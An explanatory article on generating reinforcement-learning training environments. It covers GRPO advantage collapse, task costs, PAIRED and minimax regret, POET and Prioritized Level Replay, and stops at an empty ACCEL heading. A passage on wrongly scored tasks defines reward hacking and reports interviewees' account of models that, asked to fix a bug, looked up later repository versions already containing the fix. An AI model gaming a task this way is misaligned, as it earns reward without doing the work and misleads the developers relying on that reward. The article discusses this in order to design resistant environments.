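# Generating training environments that expose an agent's weaknesses

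## What is a training environment, and why generate one?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. The agent practises in an environment, an interactive program with a hidden state that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. An environment might be a maze on a small grid, or a working copy of a spreadsheet or code repository in which a language model has to finish office work or fix a bug. Environment generation means producing these programs automatically. A designer, which may be a search procedure, a neural network or a language model, makes or chooses the environments, and the agent, called the learner, trains on them. Much of the research tries to make the designer respond to the learner, so that training concentrates on what the learner cannot yet do.

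### The parts of an environment

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, a word-guessing game that fits in one short Python class. The program picks a secret word from a list of four (*spade*, *trace*, *lemon*, *graph*), and the player gets six guesses. For each guess, the program returns five characters, one per letter: G for a letter in the right place, Y for a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a dash for a letter not in the word. If the secret word is *graph*, the guess *spade* returns "-YG--".

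Researchers usually model such a program as a partially observable Markov decision process. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define one by seven components, which look like this in the game:

- *S*, the set of states. A state is the secret word together with the number of guesses left.
- *A*, the set of actions. An action is a guess.
- *T*, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Here the count of guesses falls by one and the word stays the same, so chance plays no part after the opening draw.
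- *R*, the reward function. A correct guess earns 1 and any other guess earns 0.
- Ω, the set of observations: the opening message and the possible strings of feedback.
- *O*, the observation function, which gives the probability of each observation from the state and action. In the game it is the rule for marking a guess.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a win on the second guess is worth 0.9 at the start of the game and a win on the sixth is worth 0.59.

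The process is a Markov one because the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. It is partially observable because the player never sees the state. The player can count the guesses but has to infer the word. (Liu and colleagues describe the environments that their system generates as fully observed, with the observation equal to the state. Their own example does not fit that description.)

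An agent needs only two functions to play. reset() starts a new game, draws the secret word and returns the opening message. step() takes a guess, advances the game and returns the feedback, the reward and two flags, one for a game that ended with a correct guess and one for a game stopped by the six-guess limit. Both functions also return a slot for extra information, which this game leaves empty. The software library OpenAI Gym made this interface popular. The interface matters for generation because anything that can write a program with these two functions can write an environment, and Liu and colleagues point out that a program can express any decision process that a computer can run.

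### Policies, rollouts, verifiers and tasks

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. Because the state is hidden, the policy uses the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to assign a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the history is the text in its context, and the action is the text it writes next. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here is a game of up to six guesses. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in a rollout, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

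The game shows how far a policy can improve. An untrained policy has to search the whole dictionary, because in the opening message it is asked for a five-letter word without being told about the list of four. A policy that has learned the list can always win by the second guess if it opens with *spade*, because the feedback is different for each of the four words.

The verifier is the part of the program that decides whether a rollout succeeded, and so sets the reward. In the game, it only checks whether the feedback is five Gs. For a coding task, it may be a suite of tests, and for a customer-service task, it may check that the database ended up in the right state. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of the field, contrasts such executable checks with rubrics and language-model judges, which are easier to write but also easier to fool.

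An environment is broader than a task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe an environment as the available actions plus the surroundings that determine their effect, and a task as an instruction plus a grader. An imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. In older reinforcement learning usage, a task is simply a particular starting state. The two usages nearly agree in the guessing game, where the program is the environment and finding *lemon* is one task.

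### What a learner gets from a group of rollouts

A training algorithm compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, because a reward of 1 alone isn't enough to determine how the policy should change. If the policy nearly always wins, for example, one more win is unremarkable. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with negative advantage less probable.

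Older methods trained a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network, runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the group's average reward instead. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

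Every action in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a wasted third guess in a winning game gets the same encouragement as the winning guess. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives these values:

| Rollouts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
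| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0 instead of undefined. Eight failures give the same result. In both cases the verifier works correctly, but the learner gets no signal from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the strength of the whole group's push on the policy equals the standard deviation in the table. This strength is greatest at an even split, which is the idea behind the learnability scores that many designers use. One success in eight gives about two thirds of the maximum.

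GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. As *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes, this penalty can still move the policy when every advantage is zero. But that movement carries no information about the task.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*, the fraction of a policy's rollouts on a task that succeed. Eight independent rollouts all succeed or all fail with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. This probability is under 1% when the pass rate is 50%, 43% when it is 90%, and 85% when it is 2%. Larger groups make some hard tasks usable but require more compute. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts includes at least one success about 73% of the time, but takes eight times as much compute as a group of eight.

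The waste is large in practice. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define the collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards are all the same. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found collapse rates of 28–45%, even though they chose their 500 training problems for intermediate difficulty. Across 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. I would not read that as a measure of the harm collapse does, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a small model on hard problems will show both more collapse and lower accuracy.

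One workaround is to resample. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects groups whose rewards are all equal and samples again. This avoids updates with no learning signal, but it cannot add tasks to a pool that has run short of useful ones.

### Why hand-built pools fall short

Hand-built environments are expensive. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes copying websites as rote software engineering, slow enough that laboratories outsource much of it. The best-known figure for total spending comes from the news outlet The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. No published account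 shows what the company then spent.

Ten thousand tasks at the prices above would cost between $2 million and $20 million, which is modest compared with the cost of computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Good tasks are harder to buy in quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to manage a growing number of task writers and to check their work. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Training on a bad task can therefore waste more than the task's price, even if the task was free, so generating tasks cheaply saves little unless they are good.

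The stronger argument for generation is that a learner uses up a fixed pool of tasks. Each successful round of training raises the pass rate on the tasks that produced a signal, until every attempt in a group passes and the signal disappears. This happens in the guessing game as soon as the policy has learned the four words. The hardest tasks may still produce only failures, but some come within reach as the learner improves, which is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. A pool with a good range of difficulty lasts longer, but it is still finite. The same interviewee suggested discarding a task at a pass rate of around 70%, well before its signal vanishes, to make room for harder ones.

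According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell it to as many customers as they can while it is still useful. Benchmarks don't help much, because a typical one for agents has a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

### Trivial, hopeless and wrongly scored tasks

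A designer can produce tasks faster than people can inspect them, and many will be useless. For example, small changes to the guessing game's word list can make the game useless.

If the list holds only one word, the task is trivial. The learner soon opens with that word every time, and every group passes.

No policy can win if the secret word is *lamp*. The program compares the two words letter by letter and stops at the end of the shorter one, so a four-letter secret can never produce the five Gs that the verifier requires. Even a player who ignored the instruction to guess a five-letter word and typed *lamp* would earn nothing.

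If the secret word is *planet*, the scoring is wrong in the other direction. The guess *plane* matches the first five letters, the comparison stops there, and the verifier rewards a wrong answer, which training would then reinforce. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning reward without accomplishing the intended task, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality in an environment. One interviewee described models that, when asked to fix a bug, looked up later versions of the repository in which a programmer had already fixed it.

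Repeated failures can mean that a task is impossible, that its verifier is broken, or that the task is sound but slightly beyond the learner's current ability, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer. Some designers instead aim for tasks with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own, because an impossible task has no such gap.

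A solvable, correctly scored task can have a low pass rate for different reasons. Suppose a learner plays the guessing game well but misreads the feedback whenever a word repeats a letter, so it loses on *geese* while learners of similar strength win. This weakness belongs to one policy, and practice on repeated letters should help. If the secret word is instead so obscure that every learner runs out of guesses, the task is just difficult, and the failure reveals little about any particular learner. A designer that searches only for low pass rates will collect both kinds of task. To separate them, it needs a comparison, such as how other policies do on the same words.

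## Why reward the designer for regret instead of the learner's failure?

Comparing a learner with another policy can show whether the learner failed because the task was impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used that comparison to set the designer's reward in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They also named the problem unsupervised environment design, in which a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, and a designer chooses the settings so that the learner learns to handle all of them.

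Their main example is a maze on a grid with 169 free tiles. The rules of movement and the reward are fixed. The free parameters are the learner's starting tile, the goal's tile and the positions of up to 50 blocks. A level is one setting of all these parameters. The learner sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid, so it has to explore.

Mathematically, this adds a set Θ of possible parameter settings to the decision process described earlier. One setting, θ, fixes the level. The setting can also change at every time step, so θ can describe a push on a robot's leg as well as a wall. The designer maps the learner's current policy to a probability distribution over Θ.

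### Random levels and impossible levels

The simplest designer ignores the learner and draws every parameter at random. This technique, called domain randomisation, is common in robotics, but in a maze the scattered blocks rarely line up. If 50 blocks land on random tiles, fewer than one level in 20,000 has a straight wall across the grid with a single gap. The difficulty also stays the same throughout training, so the learner keeps meeting easy levels long after it has mastered them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that, in the formal framework, domain randomisation is the case where the designer gets the same payoff whatever it builds.

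An obvious alternative is to reward the designer when the learner fails. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the environments and the policies, defines this minimax designer as one that picks the level θ where policy π has the lowest expected return, *U*(π, θ). In the maze, the designer can get the maximum reward by walling off the goal. Every rollout then fails, just as every game fails when the secret word is *lamp*, and the learner gets no signal.

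Both designers correspond to old rules for making decisions when nobody knows the probabilities. Averaging over random levels follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely. Preparing for the worst level follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle. Dennis and colleagues instead used Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

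### Regret in a small example

As a formula, the regret of policy π on level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = *U*(π*, θ) − *U*(π, θ), where π* is the best policy for θ.

Suppose there are three levels and only two policies, A and B.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regret of B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

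Level 3 is impossible, so policies A and B both have a worst-case return of 0 and maximin ranks them equally. Both also have zero regret on level 3, so a designer rewarded for regret gains nothing by building it. On the other levels, A falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.5 and B by at most 0.4, so minimax regret favours B.

B also has the higher average return, 0.37 to 0.33, but the averages depend on how often each level appears. If a random generator produced level 1 twice as often as each of the others, A would lead by 0.50 to 0.43, while the regrets would stay the same.

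The learner can do better still by mixing the two policies. If it plays A with probability *q*, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − *q*) on level 1 and 0.5*q* on level 2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 4/9, where both are about 0.22.

The designer's best reply is also a mixture, with level 1 chosen 5/9 of the time and level 2 chosen 4/9 of the time. Against this mixture, A and B both earn 0.56 on average, so the learner gains nothing by changing its odds. Both levels produce a regret of 0.22, so the designer gains nothing by changing its odds either. The two mixtures therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

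### When minimax regret means success

Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy does too, provided returns meet two conditions. Every return must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of returns within either group. The policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has regret smaller than the gap on every level, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap.

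An example with five levels shows how minimising the largest regret differs from maximising the average score. One policy earns 75 on every level. Each of five specialists earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each specialist. Training on random levels favours a specialist because it averages 80, even though it fails on one level. Minimising the largest regret favours the steady policy, whose largest regret is 25, against 100 for a specialist.

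However, the proof assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a given level, and a policy that randomises can succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A learner that picks one of the five specialists at random averages 80 on every level, so its regret is 20. That is lower than the steady policy's 25, yet the learner fails one attempt in five. This can't happen if some policy earns the best possible return on every level, because the smallest possible regret is then zero.

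The mazes in the same paper don't meet the conditions either. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), which ranges from 0.1 to nearly 1, while failing earns 0. The rewards for success vary by much more than the gap between the worst success and a failure. With a limit of 250 steps, failing a maze whose shortest solution takes 240 steps gives a regret of only 0.14, while taking 100 unnecessary steps in an easy maze gives a regret of 0.36. Minimax regret could therefore favour a policy that gives up on the longest mazes.

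### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a newly built level. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains a second agent to stand in for the best policy. The learner is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. The designer is a third neural network, which also learns by reinforcement. Each round of training goes as follows:

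1. The designer starts with an empty grid and places the agent, the goal and then the blocks, one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several rollouts on the finished level.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.
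5. All three networks update their policies.

Suppose the antagonist reaches the goal once, in 50 steps, and the protagonist never does. The antagonist's best return is 1 − 0.9 × 50/250 = 0.82 and the protagonist's return is 0, so the designer's reward is 0.82. If the designer walls off the goal, both agents get a return of 0 and the designer's reward is also 0. The designer's reward is also close to 0 when both agents reach the goal quickly.

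The estimate uses the antagonist's best rollout because a single success proves that a route exists. In a game of chance, this would inflate the estimate. With four rollouts each, two identical agents that win half their games by luck would produce an average estimate of 0.44, even if no policy could do better.

The reward also favours easy levels that the protagonist can't yet solve. A maze that takes the antagonist 150 steps earns the designer 0.46, while the 50-step maze earns 0.82. Once the protagonist learns the short maze, that reward disappears and the designer has to look for a harder one. A curriculum can therefore emerge without anyone specifying an order of difficulty.

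In a variant of step 4, both agents train on the maze's ordinary reward and only the designer's reward depends on regret. Dennis and colleagues found that learners trained this way solved longer mazes, and they suspect that the other agent's luck makes regret a noisy reward. They still trained the agents on regret for their tests on unfamiliar mazes.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

The main theorem is that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and designer jointly play their best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and designer as a single player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

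The protagonist's policy *P* and the other side's strategy *D* are best responses to each other, and together they produce regret *R*(*P*, *D*). Because *D* is a best response to *P*, this is the largest regret that *P* can suffer. Because *P* is a best response to *D*, any other policy would suffer at least as much regret against *D*. No other policy can therefore have a lower maximum regret than *P*.

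An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many policies and levels and the players can randomise. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) restricts its proofs to finite cases. But the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning among several agents may not converge. Even at an equilibrium, the theorem limits only the largest regret, and Beukman and colleagues show that learning can stall on other levels where the policy could still improve.

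The requirement of a joint best response is also hard to meet. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal, so the agent has to find a key first. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can use keys, and the designer never builds a maze that needs one. If only the designer changes and builds such a maze, both agents fail and the designer earns nothing. If only the antagonist changes and learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because no maze requires them. The three networks can therefore be in equilibrium while the protagonist has a large true regret on every maze that needs a key. The designer and antagonist could expose this weakness by changing together, but they may never do so if each learns separately.

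Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since otherwise the protagonist could gain by copying the antagonist. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to websites, points out that, in practice, the designer can't keep training the protagonist once the antagonist stops improving.

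Dennis and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting whichever agent was doing better act as the antagonist, or by drawing on a population of agents. Both versions did worse than the original. They suggest this happened because a designer can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with minimax designers. Only PAIRED's designer kept building solvable mazes with longer and longer routes, and its learner solved longer mazes than learners trained with the other methods.

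The way the designer built mazes made a large difference. When it chose a tile for each object, the learner eventually solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 15 steps. When it went through the grid tile by tile and decided what to put on each, the average was about 2 steps. This is probably because an untrained designer using the second method mostly builds impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, so the estimated regret is zero everywhere and the designer has nothing to learn from. Rewarding regret removes the incentive to build impossible mazes, but the designer still has to find solvable ones by chance.

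The researchers then tested the learners on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners succeeded 40% of the time, against 10% for minimax training and 0% for domain randomisation. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded 18% of the time, against 0% for both other methods.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reported that PAIRED's comparison with domain randomisation had been unfair. The random mazes had contained at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED's designer could place 50. When both could use 50, random mazes produced the better learner. These mazes still rarely had long walls, but they were complicated enough to teach navigation. When both were limited to 25, PAIRED still outperformed minimax training but not domain randomisation. The average return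 over eight test mazes was 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax training.

In the locomotion experiment, the designer applied extra torque to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot at every time step. Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on this torque from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the minimax designer drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's designer had the same strength but kept the task feasible, and its learner performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction. The researchers did not test random torques, so this experiment also supports regret only over rewarding the learner's failure.

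### Why PAIRED is hard to train

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) examines why PAIRED did worse in practice than its theory suggests. The designer makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, so it is hard to work out which block made a maze useful. Both agents are also changing, so a level that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing now. The paper identifies two resulting failures.

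The designer settled too early on a narrow range of maze layouts. Its mazes became sparser as training went on, and the learner got little practice at navigation.

In CarRacing, a driving game where the designer lays out a track by placing 12 control points, early tracks favoured the antagonist and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about two million steps of training, yet after five million the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple loops that the antagonist handled easily. An easy track that only the antagonist can drive produces high regret, so the designer had no incentive to change the tracks, and the reward that should have created a curriculum kept the protagonist stuck.

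Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. They gave it to the designer and both agents. The second was behaviour cloning, which penalises the protagonist when its action probabilities differ from the antagonist's, so that the protagonist learns from the antagonist on levels the antagonist can already solve. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

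They tested the trained agents on 20 copies of Formula One tracks and 12 unfamiliar mazes. The last row shows, for each setting, the strongest competing method that selects or edits random levels instead of training a designer.

| Method | Mean return, racing | Solve rate, trained on 25-block mazes | Solve rate, trained on 0–60-block mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
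| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Rival without a trained designer | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. Cloning helped less reliably, and the best combination was different each time. A user who doesn't know which version suits a new environment should expect worse results than the best figure in each column. The researchers also tuned their hyperparameters on three of the racing tracks and three of the mazes included in these averages, which may inflate the results slightly. Even so, a learned designer beat the rival method in racing and came close in the 25-block mazes.

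Mediratta and colleagues also tested the regret estimate without a trained designer. They kept the learner and the antagonist but replaced the designer with a procedure that makes random edits to levels and keeps those with high regret. With one-way cloning, this hybrid produced their best maze result, solving the test mazes in 79% of attempts, compared with 75% for the rival method.

### What came after PAIRED

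PAIRED is now mainly a historical starting point. Its immediate successors were replay methods, which save useful random levels and reuse them, and mutation methods, which also make small changes to saved levels. Most of them drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the learner's own results. *PACE* (2026) describes replay as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist. Mead and colleagues report that replay methods generally outperform learned designers, mainly because learning to build levels is hard.

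A recent comparison suggests that the stabilised versions are still unreliable. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula. One robot, Go1, succeeded on 29% of fairly easy random terrains after training with original PAIRED, compared with 35% after domain randomisation and 62% after a simple curriculum that moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds. PAIRED also needed twice as much simulation, because the antagonist's practice didn't count towards the shared budget.

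PAIRED with two-way cloning did best of the 14 methods on unfamiliar terrain for the robot Spot, at 23%, but on another robot, Go2, it succeeded on only 0.2% of the random terrains. Domain randomisation at full difficulty was never among the leading methods on any robot, but random terrain at low difficulty often was. Starting with easy levels may therefore provide much of what a trained designer is supposed to provide.

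Learned designers may still be useful where good levels are too rare to find by chance. Mead and colleagues argue that this happens as environments grow, and they make the designer easier to train by building each maze only as the learner explores it. The designer can then receive rewards along the way, and it doesn't have to learn from blocks that the learner never sees. Their method matched or exceeded replay in small mazes and did substantially better in larger ones. It uses no antagonist and estimates regret from the learner's own predictions of its future reward. Liu and colleagues also estimate regret without an antagonist, by measuring how much a language model improves when it receives a hint.

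## How can good environments be found by search and replay?

POET, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, three influential methods developed between 2019 and 2022, search for useful levels instead of training a network to build them. These methods now serve mostly as baselines, but current systems for training language models reuse several of their parts.

### POET: courses and walkers that evolve together

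*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacle courses. Courses vary in the roughness of the ground and the sizes of gaps, stumps and stairs. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent. It builds up a population of about 20 courses, each with its own agent, by repeating four steps:

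1. **Mutate.** Pick courses whose agents score at least 200 and change their obstacle settings at random, for example by making stumps 0.2 units higher or lower.
2. **Filter.** Keep a new course only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Give priority to the most novel courses, and retire the oldest ones when the population is full.
3. **Train.** Improve each agent on its own course. Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies, which try 512 random variations of a network's weights and shift the weights towards the variations that scored well.
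4. **Transfer.** Try the other agents on each course, both as they are and after one step of training there. If one of them beats the current agent, a copy takes its place.

The last step can get an agent out of a bad habit. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright agent back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training.

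To test whether this roundabout process was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on courses that POET had built and solved. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

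They also tried a simple curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings towards a target course whenever the agent scored 200. Agents trained this way often solved the easiest of three classes of POET's courses but failed on the two harder ones. POET itself solved no courses in the hardest class when the researchers switched off transfer.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course chosen in advance. The curriculum's budget also covered only the training along the successful line of descent, not the unsuccessful branches. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

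*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed how the algorithm measures novelty. The original compared obstacle settings, which works only for this kind of course. The new version runs all current and past agents on a course and ranks them. An agent that walks with one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where it wastes energy, but may come first among high stumps. A course that reorders the agents counts as a new kind of challenge. In the original set of courses, the new measure produced the same variety as the old one but needed 82% more computation.

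Because this measure doesn't depend on obstacle settings, small neural networks could generate terrain of almost any shape. The researchers then repeated the direct-training test on 15 courses. They also tried a curriculum that raised the terrain from flat ground in steps of 2%. Both approaches solved courses from early in POET's runs but did significantly worse than POET on later ones.

POET produces a collection of specialists, and its 50-to-300 filter suits only this robot's scoring system. The two later methods train a single agent and use the errors in its predictions to decide which levels to keep.

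### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, assumed that the designer can't control how levels are made. It can only ask a generator for a random level and return to that level later by its identifying number. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) works as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or a saved one.
2. Draw a new level from the generator, or choose a saved one with the sampling formula below.
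3. Play a rollout and train on it.
4. Use the rollout to compute the level's score, and record when the learner last played it.

The sampling formula combines a level's rank by score with its age, which is the number of episodes since the learner last played it. The chance of replaying level *i* is

*P*(*i*) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × ageᵢ / Σⱼ ageⱼ.

A smaller β concentrates replay on the top-ranked levels, and ρ sets how much age matters. With both at 0.3, which later maze experiments used, a buffer of three levels gives these chances:

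| Level | Score | Age | Share from rank | Share from age | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Level C has the lowest score but is more likely to be replayed than B because its score is older. A score reflects the policy that last played the level, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In the original experiments, PLR helped only when the formula used both rank and age.

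Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained with PLR had a 28% higher average test return than agents trained with uniform sampling, with significant gains in ten games. In mazes labelled by difficulty, PLR gradually moved to harder levels without access to the labels.

### Scores from prediction errors

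The score relies on the critic, the baseline-predicting network that GRPO drops. The critic estimates the future return *V*(*s*) from each state *s*. Its error at one step is

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

which is positive when the step turned out better than the critic predicted. A weighted sum adds up the errors from step *t* to the end of the rollout:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

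Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. The original PLR and its robust successor use three scores, each averaged over the steps of a rollout:

- **Absolute value loss**, |*A*ₜ|, measures the size of the error in either direction. The original PLR uses this score.
- **Positive value loss**, max(*A*ₜ, 0), counts only results that were better than predicted.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo**, *R*max − *V*(*s*ₜ), compares the prediction with the highest return the learner has ever achieved on the level.

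A simplified case shows how they differ. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, γ and λ are both 1, and the critic makes the same prediction throughout a rollout. *A*ₜ is then the final result minus the prediction, and the average scores are:

| Level | Prediction | Absolute value loss | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
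| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solved one time in eight | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible but looks ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first three rows show that levels at the edge of the learner's ability score well because their mixed results are harder to predict than constant success or failure. When the critic is accurate, positive value loss equals *p*(1 − *p*), the usual learnability score.

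The last row shows a danger of absolute value loss. In a maze where the learner sees only a small patch, the critic may predict success even though a wall seals off the goal, and the resulting error looks like an opportunity to learn. In their work on replay-guided design, Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced absolute value loss with the other two scores, which they considered closer to regret.

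All three scores miss a solvable level that the learner has never solved. This is a drawback of dropping PAIRED's second agent, which could have shown that a solution exists.

### Why the robust version trains on less data

Jiang and colleagues also changed when the learner trains. The learner plays a rollout on each new random level and the algorithm computes a score, but only rollouts on saved levels update the policy.

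The reason comes from modelling PLR as a game between the learner and two designers. One designer chooses the levels with the highest regret and the other chooses at random. Random levels reward a policy for doing well on common layouts, even if it does badly on rare ones. Suppose a fraction ε of the training levels comes from the random designer, and returns lie between *B*⁻ and *B*⁺. At a Nash equilibrium, the learner's largest regret is then within

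2ε(*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)

of the smallest possible value. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training levels are random, this limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 10% random levels it is 0.2. With none it is zero, and the learner has a minimax-regret policy.

The theorem assumes a designer that can choose the highest-regret level of all, but the buffer contains only levels that random search has found, ranked by an imperfect score. Training may also never reach an equilibrium, as with PAIRED. The change still worked well in practice. In CarRacing, the robust version did significantly better than the original on the Formula One tracks, even though it spent half its rollouts on scoring and so made half as many updates. In mazes, the reported improvement is for equal numbers of updates, so the robust version needed more simulation.

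### ACCEL: editing the levels worth keeping

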